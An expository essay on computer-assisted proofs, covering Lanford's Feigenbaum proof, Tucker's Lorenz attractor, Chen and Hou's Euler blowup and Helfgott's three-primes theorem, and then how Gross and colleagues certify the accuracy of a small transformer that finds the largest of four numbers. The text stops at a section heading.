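If we fix a number μ, start with x = 0 and repeatedly replace x with 1 − μx², the results settle to one value when μ is small. As μ increases, they alternate between two values, then cycle through four, then eight. The values of μ at which these doublings occur approach about 1.401155, and the gaps between them shrink by a factor that approaches 4.669. In the 1970s Mitchell Feigenbaum found the same factor for many other formulas and proposed an explanation.

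The explanation concerns an operation T on functions. T applies a function ψ twice and rescales the result:

Tψ(x) = −(1/a)·ψ(ψ(−ax)), where a = −ψ(1).

Feigenbaum conjectured that T leaves some function g unchanged. He also conjectured that, near g, T shrinks differences between functions in every direction except one, in which it stretches them by a factor of about 4.669.

*A computer-assisted proof of the Feigenbaum conjectures* (Lanford, 1982) proved this, starting from an explicit polynomial of degree 20. The unknown g has infinitely many coefficients, so Lanford measured the distance between two functions by summing the differences between their suitably scaled coefficients. He bounded the effect of T on small differences for every function within 0.01 of the polynomial. The stretching factor in the special direction is within 0.148 of 4.669, and the factor for all other directions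 together is at most 0.719. A difference in the special direction can also produce a difference in the other directions at most 0.756 times as large, and the factor for the reverse effect is at most 0.560.

These four numbers summarise an infinite table. Lanford bounded all but finitely many of its entries with ordinary analysis, and a computer bounded the rest with interval arithmetic.

Applying T repeatedly would not lead to g, because each application would multiply any error in the special direction by more than four. Lanford used a variant of Newton's method, as in the square root example. It divides the failure by 3.669 (the stretching factor minus 1) in the special direction, and simply applies T in the others. The stretching factor of the new map is at most the larger of two sums:

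0.148/3.669 + 0.756 ≈ 0.80 and 0.560/3.669 + 0.719 ≈ 0.87.

Lanford could therefore take Z = 0.9. The new map moves the polynomial by less than 4×10⁻⁶, so he could take Y = 4×10⁻⁶. With r = 0.01, the left-hand side of the condition is 0.000004 + 0.009 = 0.009004, which is less than r, so g exists. Fairly crude bounds on the stretching were good enough because Y could have been as large as 0.001, 250 times its actual value.

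The same four bounds also show that T stretches in only one direction. To prove this, Lanford needed (4.521 − 1)(1 − 0.719) ≈ 0.99 to exceed 0.560 × 0.756 ≈ 0.42.

Lanford estimated that someone with a non-programmable calculator could check a minimal version of these estimates in a few days. He had not proved that a certain curve of functions crosses a certain surface at an angle rather than just touching it, but he called this "almost certainly true". *Computing a solution of Feigenbaum's functional equation in polynomial time* builds on the map Lanford used to prove that g exists, and shows that an efficient algorithm can calculate the coefficients of g to any accuracy.

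### Tucker and the Lorenz attractor

In 1963 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published a simplified model of convection in the air:

x′ = 10(y − x), y′ = 28x − y − xz, z′ = xy − (8/3)z.

Simulated trajectories of the Lorenz equations trace out a shape like a butterfly's wings, but two trajectories that start very close together soon separate. Rounding errors therefore ruin any long simulation, and for decades nobody knew whether the equations had the chaotic attractor that simulations showed. Warwick Tucker announced a proof that they do in a 1999 note, *The Lorenz attractor exists*. *Machine-checked mathematics* (Mahboubi, 2016) lists the result among theorems whose only known proofs depend on running a computer program.

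The bounds on a long trajectory would soon become useless, so Tucker followed each trajectory for only one circuit. The plane z = 27 cuts across the butterfly, and trajectories that pass down through it later do so again, with some exceptions. Tucker used small rectangles to cover the part of the plane that the simulated attractor crosses. A program used interval arithmetic to follow each rectangle around the circuit, splitting it whenever it grew too large.

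Every piece landed back inside the covered region, so a trajectory that starts there keeps returning there. The program also followed a narrow cone of directions at each point. It showed that each cone lands inside the cone at its destination, and that repeated circuits stretch lengths along those directions. This stretching makes the motion chaotic, so Tucker also had to prove that small differences grow. The growth over a single circuit was small enough for the computer to bound.

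The exceptions are trajectories that run into the origin, an equilibrium where the motion stops. Close to the origin, distances grow like e^(11.83t) in one direction and shrink like e^(−2.67t) and e^(−22.83t) in two others. The trajectories that end at the origin form a surface. If a trajectory enters a small cube around the origin at a distance ε from that surface, with the size of the cube as the unit of length, it takes a time of about ln(1/ε)/11.83 to leave. This time grows without limit as ε approaches zero, so a program that advances in steps would need more and more of them, and its ranges would widen at each one.

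Tucker therefore treated the cube by mathematical analysis. A change of variables makes the equations almost linear inside it, with a proved bound on the remaining error. Linear equations have exact solutions, so a formula gives a trajectory's exit point directly from its entry point. For exactly linear equations, a trajectory that enters at height 1 leaves at height ε^(2.67/11.83), or about ε^0.225. If ε is one millionth, the exit height is about 0.044. The formula works for every positive ε, however small, and the program resumes once the trajectory leaves the cube. Fabian Immler later checked the computation with the proof assistant Isabelle.

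Hales and colleagues divided the work in a similar way for the inequalities with zero slack at a corner.

### Chen and Hou on the Euler equations

The Euler equations describe the flow of a fluid without viscosity. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow with finite energy can develop a singularity, or "blow up", meaning that the vorticity (the local rate of spin) becomes infinite in a finite time. Guo Luo and Thomas Hou found numerical evidence that this happens at the wall of a cylinder containing a swirling fluid, but this was not a proof, because a simulation cannot follow the flow to infinity. Chen and Hou (2022) proved the blowup in *Stable nearly self-similar blowup of the 2D Boussinesq and 3D Euler equations*.

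In the simulations, the flow at later times looks like the flow at earlier times on a different scale (Quanta Magazine, 2022). Chen and Hou rewrote the equations in coordinates that zoom in at the matching rate. In these coordinates, the blowup becomes a fixed pattern, called the profile, and infinite rescaled time corresponds to finite real time. They had to prove that a flow starting near the profile stays near it for all rescaled time. Most of the work concerns the two-dimensional Boussinesq equations, which behave almost like the Euler equations near the wall, and further estimates cover the difference.

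Nobody has a formula for the profile, so Chen and Hou built an approximate one from polynomial pieces and explicit functions. Near the point where the singularity forms, the local part of its residual is below 2×10⁻¹². Let E(t) measure the distance between the flow and the approximate profile at rescaled time t. In simplified form, their estimates say that

dE/dt ≤ −λE + CE² + ε.

Here λ is the rate at which small disturbances die away, C limits the nonlinear effects and ε bounds the residual. Suppose that E rises to 2ε/λ. The right-hand side is then

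−2ε + 4Cε²/λ² + ε = −ε(1 − 4Cε/λ²),

which is negative if 4Cε < λ². E would have to be falling at that level, so a flow that starts below it can never rise past it. The condition also shows how costly a weak stability estimate is. If the best provable λ is half as large, the residual has to be four times smaller.

The full proof uses a much more complicated measure of distance and keeps the distance below 5×10⁻⁶. This guarantees that the rescaled vorticity stays within 0.001 of the profile and that one of the scaling rates stays within 0.0005 of the profile's value, about −1.029. The flow blows up in finite time if this rate stays safely below zero, and its distance from zero is about 2,000 times the permitted error. The hard part of the proof was showing that disturbances die away.

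The disturbances die away partly because the rescaled flow carries them outwards from the singular point. Chen and Hou give disturbances more weight near that point, so each one counts for less as it moves away. However, the velocity at any point depends on the vorticity everywhere, and these long-range effects are not small. Standard inequalities bound them, but the constants are usually unstated or too large. Chen and Hou had to derive sharper inequalities, and even those were not enough on their own.

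Chen and Hou therefore separated out a part of the long-range effect that acts through fewer than 50 fixed patterns. For each pattern, they used a computer to solve the linearised equation approximately, with a guaranteed error bound, and to show how the response fades. The general inequalities then had to cover only the remainder. In the second part of *Stable nearly self-similar blowup* (2023), they report that they could not have proved stability without this step. The second part also contains the rigorous numerical bounds used to verify a finite list of explicit inequalities.

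Chen and Hou needed actual numbers for all the constants. If the profile were exact, ε would be zero, and it would be enough to know that λ is positive and C is finite. Because the profile is approximate, they had to check that 4Cε < λ², which is impossible if C is only known to exist. They rejected some standard abstract methods for this reason. Their theorem does not show that the flow converges to an exact profile, and whether an exact smooth profile exists is still open.

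### Profiles found by neural networks

Neural networks can now carry out the first step, finding an approximate solution. A physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes a position as input and returns quantities such as the vorticity there. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the residual, the amount by which these outputs fail to satisfy the equation, at sampled points. The result is a candidate whose measured residual is small. A proof needs a bound on the residual that also holds between the sampled points, and a stability constant.

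*Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025) used PINNs to find new singularities in several fluid equations. They are unstable, meaning that a tiny disturbance in certain directions takes the flow away from the blowup. The paper found these directions numerically by linearising the equations around each candidate. *Resolving Sharp Gradients of Unstable Singularities to Machine Precision via Neural Networks* (2025) then reduced the residuals for many of the candidates to around 10⁻¹³, the level of rounding error. *Singularity Formation* (2026) reports a training error for the Boussinesq equations four orders of magnitude smaller than an earlier PINN's. These results are numerical, and the last two papers present them as starting points for computer-assisted proofs.

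In September 2026 Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar went further, proposing a candidate singularity for the Euler equations in unbounded space, where no wall helps to hold it in place. Their announcement on the blog Anima on AI, *Stable Singularity of the Euler Equations on R^3 without forcing* (2026), explains that PINNs often converge to a trivial solution. A fluid at rest, for example, satisfies the equations but never blows up, so minimizing the residual alone can lead to the wrong answer. They added constraints to steer the training, then converted the network's output into splines (smoothly joined polynomial pieces), which are easier to bound rigorously. The next day, the mathematician Terence Tao wrote that the candidate seemed numerically stable but that a rigorous proof of stability was still missing and might take enormous effort (Tao, 2026).

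Two months later, Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that the Euler equations blow up in three dimensions without a wall or an outside force, and the proof has a formal version in Lean. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) reports this result and a proof by Alpöge and Buckmaster that the Navier–Stokes equations, which include viscosity, also blow up. Both teams relied heavily on AI. The Navier–Stokes proof follows this section's approach, starting from a numerical approximate solution and proving rigorously that an exact one lies nearby.

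The Navier–Stokes proof also separates the general argument from the computation, much like Q and C in a network certificate. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Lean part has about 600,000 lines and assumes that a suitable numerical profile exists. The profile and a separate check in 128-bit interval arithmetic were still unreleased on 21 November. The formal proof therefore covered what follows from the profile but not the evidence that it exists.

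OpenAI's proof of September 2026, *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes*, avoids the stability step. It considers a fluid under an external force and defines that force as the residual of the chosen flow, so the flow satisfies the equations exactly. The hard part is finding a flow that blows up while the force stays smooth. The theorem covers only the equations with that force.

### Closeness to the weights

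When someone certifies a neural network, the idealised model serves as the approximate solution. The certificate is equally valid whether that model comes from careful study, a lucky guess or another AI system. The network already exists, so there is no need to prove that a true solution exists. The proof has to show that the network's outputs stay close to the idealised model's, which requires a bound on how the effects of differences in the weights spread, since later layers can enlarge them.

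Suppose every real weight is within 0.001 of its idealised value, and the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealised model. If we can prove that the lead changes by at most 1,000 times the largest difference in the weights, then the lead falls by at most 1 point and the real network is certainly right. If the best factor we can prove is 10,000, the lead could fall by 10 points, so the input does not count as certified. Without a proven factor, we could conclude nothing about the real network's answer, even if the weights matched to six decimal places.

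Lanford, like Chen and Hou, could also compute a better approximation if the residual of the equation was too large. Lanford published forty coefficients of g, enough to bring the proved error down to about 10⁻²³ on the interval that matters. But the gap between a trained network and a given explanation is fixed, so calculating with more digits doesn't reduce it. One has to explain more of the weights or prove a better bound on how the differences spread.

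Chen and Hou's subtraction suggests that one can improve a bound by finding the few directions in which differences worsen it most and computing their effect separately. This worked for them because fewer than 50 directions were enough. If noise in a network affects the output about equally through thousands of directions, handling 50 of them separately would barely change the worst-case bound.

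## Bounding a residual that looks random: the three-primes theorem

The three-primes theorem states that every odd number greater than 5 is a sum of three primes. For example, 21 = 3 + 7 + 11. Christian Goldbach and Leonhard Euler discussed the question in letters in 1742, and Harald Helfgott proved the theorem in *The ternary Goldbach conjecture is true* (2013). Of the residuals in the landmark proofs, Helfgott's is the most like noise. Chen and Hou could compute the worst part of their remainder separately, but Helfgott's residual spreads over almost the whole range of a continuous variable, and nobody can calculate it precisely.

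In *The ternary Goldbach problem* (2014), Helfgott compares the primes with a random set of odd numbers of the same density. For a random set, once enough small cases have been checked, it is fairly easy to show that exceptions are very unlikely. The primes are a fixed set, so a proof has to show that they behave enough like a random one.

### The circle method

Write e(t) for e^(2πit), the point on the unit circle that one reaches after t turns. For a number α between 0 and 1, which we can think of as a frequency, let

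S(α) = Σ (log p)·e(αp),

where the sum runs over the primes p up to N. Each prime contributes an arrow of length log p, pointing in the direction αp turns. About one in log n of the numbers near n is prime, so the arrows have a total length of about N. The number of ways to write N as a sum of three primes, with each way weighted by the three logarithms, is

R(N) = ∫ S(α)³·e(−Nα) dα,

with α running from 0 to 1. To see why, multiply out the cube. Each triple of primes gives a term containing e(α(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − N)). If the three primes sum to N, this is 1 for every α. If they don't, it goes round the circle a whole number of times and integrates to zero. So if R(N) is positive, N is a sum of three primes.

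S(α) is large near some fractions with small denominators. At α = 1/2, the arrows for all odd primes point in the same direction, so almost nothing cancels. At α = 1/3, about half the primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 3 and half leave remainder 2. The two directions average to −1/2, so S has about half its maximum size. At α = 1/5, the four directions average to −1/4.

Hardy and Littlewood, who developed the method, called narrow intervals around such fractions the major arcs and everything else the minor arcs. Mathematicians can estimate S accurately on the major arcs, which supply the main term. They can only bound the size of S on the minor arcs, so that part of the integral is the residual. Helfgott's major arcs surround fractions with denominators up to 300,000 and, for N around 10²⁷, cover less than one part in 10¹⁴ of the range of α.

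Such a tiny part of the range can dominate because cubing exaggerates the peaks. With only two primes, the integral would contain S² instead. The integral of |S|² over all frequencies is about N log N, while the main term is only about N. A bound that ignores the directions on the minor arcs would then exceed the main term by a factor of about log N, which is 62 when N is 10²⁷. Knowing the exact size of S at every frequency would not help. With three primes there is an extra factor of S, so the residual is at most

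(largest |S| on the minor arcs) × N log N,

and the main term is about N². This is enough if |S| on the minor arcs stays below roughly 1/62 of the total length of the arrows.

### Expected and provable cancellation

When N arrows of length 1 point in independent random directions, their sum typically has length about √N, because its squared length is N plus a term for each pair of different arrows, and the pair terms average to zero. If the primes up to 10²⁷, weighted by their logarithms, behaved like this, S would have size about 2.5×10¹⁴. That is about 4×10¹² times smaller than the total length of the arrows, and a factor of about 62 would be enough.

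At the edge of the minor arcs, Helfgott could prove only that S is at most 4.1% of its greatest possible size, a reduction by a factor of about 24. The true size there should be far smaller. The pattern at 1/3 and 1/5 suggests that near 1/q, where q is a prime just above 300,000, S is about 1/300,000 of its greatest possible size.

A simpler sum from the same proof has a similar gap. The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if a square greater than 1 divides n. Otherwise it is 1 or −1, depending on whether n has an even or odd number of prime factors. Its signs look random, and Helfgott needed to bound

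m(x) = Σ μ(n)/n, over n ≤ x.

The best explicit bound on |m(x)| in the report by Davenport and colleagues is 0.0144/log x, due to Olivier Ramaré. Helfgott proved that |m(x)| is at most √(2/x) for every x up to 10¹⁴ by running a program with interval arithmetic for a couple of weeks on an ordinary PC. At x = 10¹⁴, Ramaré's bound is about 4.5×10⁻⁴ and Helfgott's is 1.4×10⁻⁷, about 3,000 times smaller. Ramaré's bound covers all larger x.

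### Why a large sum needs a pattern

Helfgott's *Minor arcs for Goldbach's problem* (2012) bounds S on the minor arcs. The argument starts from Vaughan's identity, which rewrites the weights on the primes in terms of products mn and so replaces S with two main kinds of sum.

In the first kind, m has a known coefficient and n runs through consecutive whole numbers:

Σ μ(m) Σ e(αmn), summing over n first.

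For a fixed m, each arrow points αm turns further round than the one before, so the path of arrows keeps circling back. If αm is 0.1 away from the nearest whole number, the inner sum never exceeds 3.24, however many terms it has. It can be large only when αm is very close to a whole number, so α must be very close to a fraction with denominator m. If α is close to a/q, the smaller values of m that can make the inner sum large are the multiples of q. Helfgott estimates their combined effect separately, using the cancellation in sums like m(x). For larger m he switches to a different fraction close to α.

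In the second kind of sum, both coefficients are irregular:

Σ aₘbₙ·e(αmn), over m and n.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that the square of this sum is at most

Σ |aₘ|² × Σ |Σ bₙ·e(αmn)|²,

where the outer sums run over m and the inner one over n. The signs of the aₘ have disappeared, and only their sizes matter. The second factor measures how strongly the sequence b lines up with the frequencies α, 2α, 3α and so on. A theorem called the large sieve limits this total when the frequencies are well separated. Any sequence can line up with one frequency, but it can't line up strongly with many separated ones at once.

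If α = 1/3, its multiples occupy only three points on the circle, so b could line up with all of them and the large sieve gives only a weak bound. If α is not close to a fraction with a small denominator, its multiples spread out and the bound is much better. S can therefore be large only because of the primes' remainders on division by small numbers, which the major arcs already account for.

This is still a worst-case bound, but it is far below the total length of the arrows because the same bₙ must be used at many frequencies. The bound depends on the products mn, which come from how primes relate to multiplication. To bound noise in network weights this way, one would have to find some other relation that links many sums.

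Each step of the argument also weakens the bound. Vaughan's identity, used without further cancellation, gives a bound of about N(log N)²/√q near a fraction with denominator q. At N = 10²⁷, (log N)² is about 3,900, so this is worse than the obvious bound N until q reaches about 15 million. Helfgott needed a useful bound once q reached about 300,000, both at this N and at every larger one, so the bound could not contain even one factor of log N. He found extra cancellation at every stage and reduced the leading term to roughly N·log q/√φ(q), where φ(q) is the number of integers from 1 to q that are coprime to q.

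Even with that, the simple product in the last section is too large. With Helfgott's constants it comes to about 1.58 at N = 10²⁷, in units where the main term is at least 1.058. Helfgott therefore divided the minor arcs into bands by denominator. The bound on |S| falls as the denominators grow, and a sharper large sieve limits how much of the integral of |S|² can come from the bands where the bound on |S| is weakest. Multiplying the two bounds band by band brings the bound on the residual down to 0.974. The main term exceeds this by at least 0.084, about 8% of its size, so R(N) is positive for every odd N from 10²⁷ upwards.

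The choice of weights contributed to this margin. The theorem needs only one way of writing N as a sum of three primes, so Helfgott could count some ways more heavily than others. He favoured triples with two primes near N/2 and a much smaller third one, which made the main term larger relative to the bound on the residual. A certificate for a network's average accuracy can't reweight inputs in this way, because the claim it certifies fixes their distribution.

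### A finite check in place of an assumption

The estimates on the major arcs depend on how evenly the primes divide among the possible remainders for each q. Dirichlet L-functions encode this distribution. Each has infinitely many zeros in a strip of the complex plane. A zero with real part β can add an error of size x^β, multiplied by a factor that depends on the weights. Here x is the scale of the primes, about N/2 in Helfgott's proof. The generalised Riemann hypothesis (GRH) states that β is 1/2 for every zero in the strip, which would make each error of order √x. Without GRH, β might be close to 1 and the error almost as large as x.

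Hardy and Littlewood assumed GRH when they proved the theorem for all sufficiently large odd numbers. Ivan Vinogradov removed the assumption in 1937, but his proof gave no explicit threshold. By 2002 the lowest proven threshold was 2×10¹³⁴⁶. Helfgott points out that a parallel computer the size of the universe, running for the age of the universe, would perform fewer than 10¹¹⁰ steps, which is too few to check every odd number below that threshold.

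For Helfgott's proof, David Platt used a computer to prove a finite part of GRH. For every q up to 300,000, he checked the zeros up to a height of 10⁸/q, or somewhat higher for some even q. That height is about 33 million for q = 3 and a few hundred for the largest q. The computation used interval arithmetic and took a few hundred thousand core-hours (hours of running time on one processor core).

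Zeros above these heights could still have had real parts close to 1. Helfgott limited their effect by choosing weights based on the bell curve e^(−t²/2), which multiply each high zero's contribution by a tiny factor. Hardy and Littlewood's weight, e^(−t), could have left a factor of about e⁻⁸, or 0.0003, which was too large. With the bell curve, the unchecked zeros add at most 5.3×10⁻²² times x, wherever they lie in the strip, and the checked zeros add at most about 3×10⁻⁸ times x at the threshold.

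But Platt's finite check made the minor arcs harder to bound. It covered only a limited range of q and height, so Helfgott had to keep the major arcs few and narrow and use weaker methods on the rest of the circle.

### Numbers below the threshold

Helfgott's first complete version, in May 2013, covered odd numbers from 10²⁹ up, and he lowered this threshold to 10²⁷ in December. Checking every smaller odd number separately would have been impossible, but another team had already verified that every even number from 4 to 4×10¹⁸ is a sum of two primes. It was therefore enough to list primes across the remaining range with gaps of at most 4×10¹⁸. Subtracting a suitable listed prime just below an odd number n leaves an even number within the verified range. That even number is a sum of two primes, so n is a sum of three.

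Helfgott and Platt (2013), in *Numerical Verification of the Ternary Goldbach Conjecture up to 8.875e30*, built such a ladder to about 8.875×10³⁰ in roughly 40,000 core-hours. They mostly used primes of the form k·2ⁿ + 1 with k < 2ⁿ, which are quick to test. The ladder reaches almost 9,000 times the final threshold of 10²⁷. Building it only to that threshold takes about 25 hours on one core, if one accepts the earlier check of even numbers.

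### Publication, formal proofs and GRH

The proof first appeared as three preprints, which Helfgott has been turning into a book. According to *Book*, his web page about the manuscript, the publisher accepted a first version in 2015 and left major revisions optional. Helfgott chose to rewrite it and asked for another round of peer review. The page, last updated in July 2024, marks the parts on sieves and major arcs as refereed, but not the part on minor arcs. Helfgott's undated *Publications* list still gives the 561-page book as "to appear" in *Annals of Mathematics Studies*.

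Formal verification has covered only some of the proof. Davenport and colleagues report a formal proof of the ladder up to 10²⁸. In Tao and Helfgott's (2026) discussion of checking a ladder in Lean, the really large computation was the verification of even numbers up to 4×10¹⁸. *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network* (Tao, 2026) describes a project to formalise numerical estimates about primes in Lean. By May 2026, the project had formalised results that include applications of prime gaps to Goldbach-type problems, but not Helfgott's bounds on the arcs. Its contributors found a few errors in the published literature, most of them minor, such as wrong final digits in many tables due to floating-point rounding. A margin of 8% could absorb errors of that size.

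GRH is now a theorem. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's model Claude, released a Lean proof of about 17 million lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it proves GRH for all Dirichlet L-functions, the form used here, and passed a full set of machine checks on 21 November. A shorter proof of the same theorems passed on 26 November.

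Helfgott's argument therefore no longer needs Platt's computation to establish where the zeros lie. The new theorem also makes an older proof of the three-primes theorem unconditional. In 1997 Dmitrii Zinoviev showed that GRH implies the result for every odd number from 10²⁰ up, and a computer check covered the smaller ones. That proof doesn't use Helfgott's bounds on the minor arcs.

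## Writing the certificate for a trained network: a transformer that finds the largest number

Helfgott knew in advance which structure to subtract, because number theorists had long understood how primes behave when divided by small numbers. Nobody designs the structure inside a trained network, so someone has to discover it before writing a proof. Gross and colleagues worked out how small transformers find the largest number in a list. They then wrote 102 versions of the proof, which rely on this explanation to different degrees, and compared the accuracy each one certifies.

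### The networks and their explanation

Each network takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and should output the largest. It has a single attention layer and no MLP. Gross and colleagues chose an easy task because formal proofs take a lot of work, and they first wanted to find out whether any argument about a trained network could beat brute force.

Each of the 151 networks was trained from a different random starting point on 384,000 random lists, about 2.3% of the 16.8 million possible lists. Their accuracy over all possible lists averages 0.9992, which means about 13,000 wrong answers per network.

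The network produces its answer at the last position, so the last number in the list has a special role. Call the numbers n₁ to n₄. Apart from two small terms that depend on position, the logit for a possible answer t is

w₁V(n₁, t) + w₂V(n₂, t) + w₃V(n₃, t) + w₄V(n₄, t) + D(n₄, t).

The fractions w₁ to w₄ sum to one, and each wᵢ is proportional to exp(A(n₄, nᵢ)). A, V and D are 64-by-64 tables, each a product of the network's weight matrices. The attention table, A, determines how much attention each number receives. The copying table, V, shows how attending to a number affects each possible answer. The direct table, D, gives the effect of the last number along a path that bypasses attention.

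Gross and colleagues studied one network closely and found that it attends more to larger numbers, then raises the logit of whatever number it attends to. They used summary statistics to confirm that the other networks work the same way.

In the attention table, the score rises by about 1.24 for each increase of 1 in the number. Since e^1.24 is about 3.5, the number 50 gets about 3.5 times as much attention as 49 and about 41 times as much as 47. In the list 12, 50, 30, 47, about 98% of the attention goes to 50.

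A singular value decomposition shows how simple this table is. It writes the table as a sum of components, each with entry σ·uᵢ·vⱼ in row i and column j, where the singular value σ measures the component's strength. A table with only one component has rank one. The attention table's first singular value is about 7,800 and its second is about 13, so the table is very nearly rank one. In the first component, vⱼ rises steadily with j, and uᵢ is almost the same for every row, so the last number hardly affects the scores.

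The diagonal entries of the copying table, where the number attended to is also the answer, are on average about 22 points above the other entries. The diagonal entry is the largest in its row for every number above about 6, and only one list in 7,000 has no number above 6.

The other parts are small. Entries in the direct table have an average size of about 2.5. When Gross and colleagues set the position-dependent attention scores to zero, mean accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993. The explanation leaves out all these parts, but a proof still has to bound them.

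### Why three distinct numbers are enough

The brute-force proof takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. The next proof is called cubic because its operation count grows with the cube of the number of possible values. It checks only "pure" lists, which contain at most three distinct numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The argument that these lists are enough starts with a single wrong answer, t, and the largest number in the list, m. Attending to a number n favours t over m by V(n, t) − V(n, m). The total effect through attention is a weighted average of these differences.

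A proof that used only the fact that a weighted average never exceeds its largest term would certify an accuracy of 0%. It could not rule out the case where m gets no attention, even though the numbers in the list determine the attention and m always gets some.

The real argument takes this into account. Suppose that, before scaling the fractions to sum to one, the largest number has attention 12 and an effect of −20 on t's advantage. Two other positions hold a number x, with attention 1 and effect +30, and a number y, with attention 3 and effect +20. The advantage of t is then

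(−240 + 30 + 60)/(12 + 1 + 3) = −150/16 ≈ −9.4.

It would be −180/14 ≈ −12.9 if both positions held x, and −120/18 ≈ −6.7 if both held y. Adding the numerators of these fractions and adding their denominators gives −300/32, the value for the mixed list. When the denominators are positive, a fraction formed this way always lies between the original two, so the mixed list is never worse than the worse of the two purer ones.

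Repeating the replacement turns any list into pure lists that contain only numbers from the original and keep its largest and last numbers. If the network is right on all of these pure lists, it is right on the original list.

Order matters slightly because of the position terms. Gross and colleagues prove that two arrangements are enough for the main term. In one, the copies of the largest number occupy the positions that attract the most attention, and in the other they occupy those that attract the least. For the effect of position on copying, the proof uses pessimal ablation, which here means assuming that the worst of the four positions receives all the attention. No real list has both this attention pattern and the attention fractions used in the main term. But the calculation takes little compute, and it loses little accuracy because the term is small.

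The proof must then turn the checks into a count of lists. Take the lists whose last number is 7 and whose first three positions hold one 50 and two numbers below 50. There are 3 × 50² = 7,500 of them, but the proof needs only 50 checks, one for each possible value below 50. If 47 values pass, the network is certainly right on the 3 × 47² = 6,627 lists in which both of the numbers that accompany the 50 in the first three positions are among those values.

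About 179,000 cases cover all 16.8 million lists. The program also multiplies out the tables once and reuses their entries, so each case takes little computation. The cubic proof needs about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and certifies an average accuracy of 0.953.

### Treating the smaller numbers as a group

In *40*, an episode of an interview podcast, Filan (2025) asked Jason Gross, the paper's lead author, how he found the proofs. Gross said he fixed a limit on the proof's length and then looked for the most useful way to divide the inputs within that limit. If the length may grow only with the square of the number of values, the proof can consider every pair of largest and last numbers, but not every combination of such a pair with a third number.

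The sub-cubic proofs therefore fix a gap, g, and cover lists in which every number other than the largest is at least g below it. They treat the smaller numbers as one group and assign it the highest attention score and the most harmful copying effect of any number in the permitted range, even if the two values belong to different numbers.

In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, attending to a smaller number typically favours some wrong answer by about 43 points. Copying the largest number favours the right answer by at least 7 points for about 96% of lists. When the smaller number is 1 below the largest, it gets about a third as much attention, which reduces its 43 points to about 13, still more than 7. When it is 3 below, the 43 points shrink to about 1.1, so the proof can assume the worst about the smaller numbers and the right answer still stays ahead.

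The gaps the proof uses are mostly between 1 and 5. For this network, the proof counts about 6.9% of all lists as wrong because they have a closer rival. A straightforward search for the best gaps takes longer than brute force, but the search isn't part of the proof. Someone checking the proof receives the gaps as a table and only has to verify that they work, much as the Kepler proof uses multipliers from a program that nobody has to trust. The proof now has only about 6,300 cases.

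### The mean+diff trick

The right answer's lead combines contributions from several paths, and a sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of their inputs. Suppose the lead over a wrong answer y is f(x, y) + g(y, z), where x is the last number and z is the largest. The proof has to find the smallest possible lead using only two of the three variables at a time. Here is a small example with two wrong answers.

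| Wrong answer | f, for the two values of x | g, for the two values of z | Smallest lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 or 11 | −8 or −7 | 2 |
| Second | 0 or 2 | 2 or 3 | 2 |

The true minimum is 2, so the network is right in every case. The simplest bound adds the smallest f, 0, to the smallest g, −8, and the result of −8 is too low to certify anything. This bound combines the second answer's f with the first answer's g, although both must refer to the same answer. The same problem arises when interval arithmetic evaluates x − x.

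The mean+diff trick moves the average of f, which is 10.5 for the first answer and 1 for the second, into g. The minimum of g becomes 10.5 − 8 = 2.5 for the first answer and 1 + 2 = 3 for the second. The values of f fall at most 1 below their averages, so the new bound is the smaller minimum less 1, or 2.5 − 1 = 1.5. This is positive, so the proof succeeds.

The trick works well here because f depends much more on y than on x. The bound it gives is valid for any f and g, but could be worse than the simple one if f varied a lot with x. Gross and colleagues could expect the trick to help because they already knew from their explanation which quantities barely vary.

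With the trick, the basic sub-cubic proof certifies 0.702. Without it, the same proof certifies 0.349 for about the same number of operations.

### Bounding tables without computing them

The attention table is the product of four weight matrices, and multiplying them out takes time. Because the table is nearly rank one, some of the proofs can avoid the full multiplication. They extract the strongest components, which are quick to multiply, and bound the remainder without calculating it.

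Attention depends only on differences between scores in the same row, so the proof needs an upper bound on the largest difference within any row of the remainder. The max row-diff trick bounds this difference for a product of two matrices by taking the largest difference within each row of the second matrix, multiplying it by the absolute value of the matching entry in the first, and adding the results.

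Suppose the row is (1, 1) and the second matrix has rows (3, 0) and (0, 3). The product is (3, 3), so the true difference between its entries is zero. The trick gives 3 + 3 = 6 because it adds the sizes of the differences within the two rows, even though those differences have opposite signs and cancel in the product. The bound is loose, but it is quick to compute and often much tighter than one based on singular values alone.

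The same approach works for the direct table. Gross and colleagues combined ten ways of handling the attention remainder with five ways of handling the direct table, each with and without mean+diff, which gives 100 sub-cubic proofs. Brute force and the cubic proof bring the total to 102. The results table gives averages for the main types of proof, with operation counts rounded to the nearest power of two.

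| Proof | Operations | Certified accuracy | With singular values instead of max row-diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | – |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.953 | – |
| Sub-cubic, all tables multiplied out | 2²¹ | 0.702 | – |
| Low-rank attention | 2²² | 0.675 | 0.284 |
| Low-rank direct path | 2²¹ | 0.633 | 0.000003 |
| Low-rank attention and direct path | 2²¹ | 0.610 | 0.000003 |
| Attention matrices kept separate throughout | 2²¹ | 0.316 | – |
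| The same, with a low-rank direct path | 2²¹ | 0.283 | – |

Without the max row-diff trick for the direct path, the certified accuracy is 0.000003, or about 57 of 16.8 million lists, so the bound is vacuous. The last two proofs apply the trick repeatedly across all four attention matrices and lose more than half of the certified accuracy, because the worst-case errors of the separate matrices multiply.

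Even 0.702 is far below the true accuracy. A network could meet that bound and still be wrong on five million lists, when the real number is around 13,000.

Using the shortest treatments of attention and the direct path lowers the certified accuracy but barely shortens the whole proof, because every proof still has to multiply out the copying table. Gross and colleagues found no way to bound that table with less computation. The attention table can be nearly rank one because it only has to order numbers by size. The copying table has to pick out each of 64 numbers, yet the network represents them in only 32 dimensions. Gross and colleagues don't know how the network does this, so they had no structure to subtract, and the copying table will keep the proof long until someone explains it.

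### Proof length as a measure of understanding

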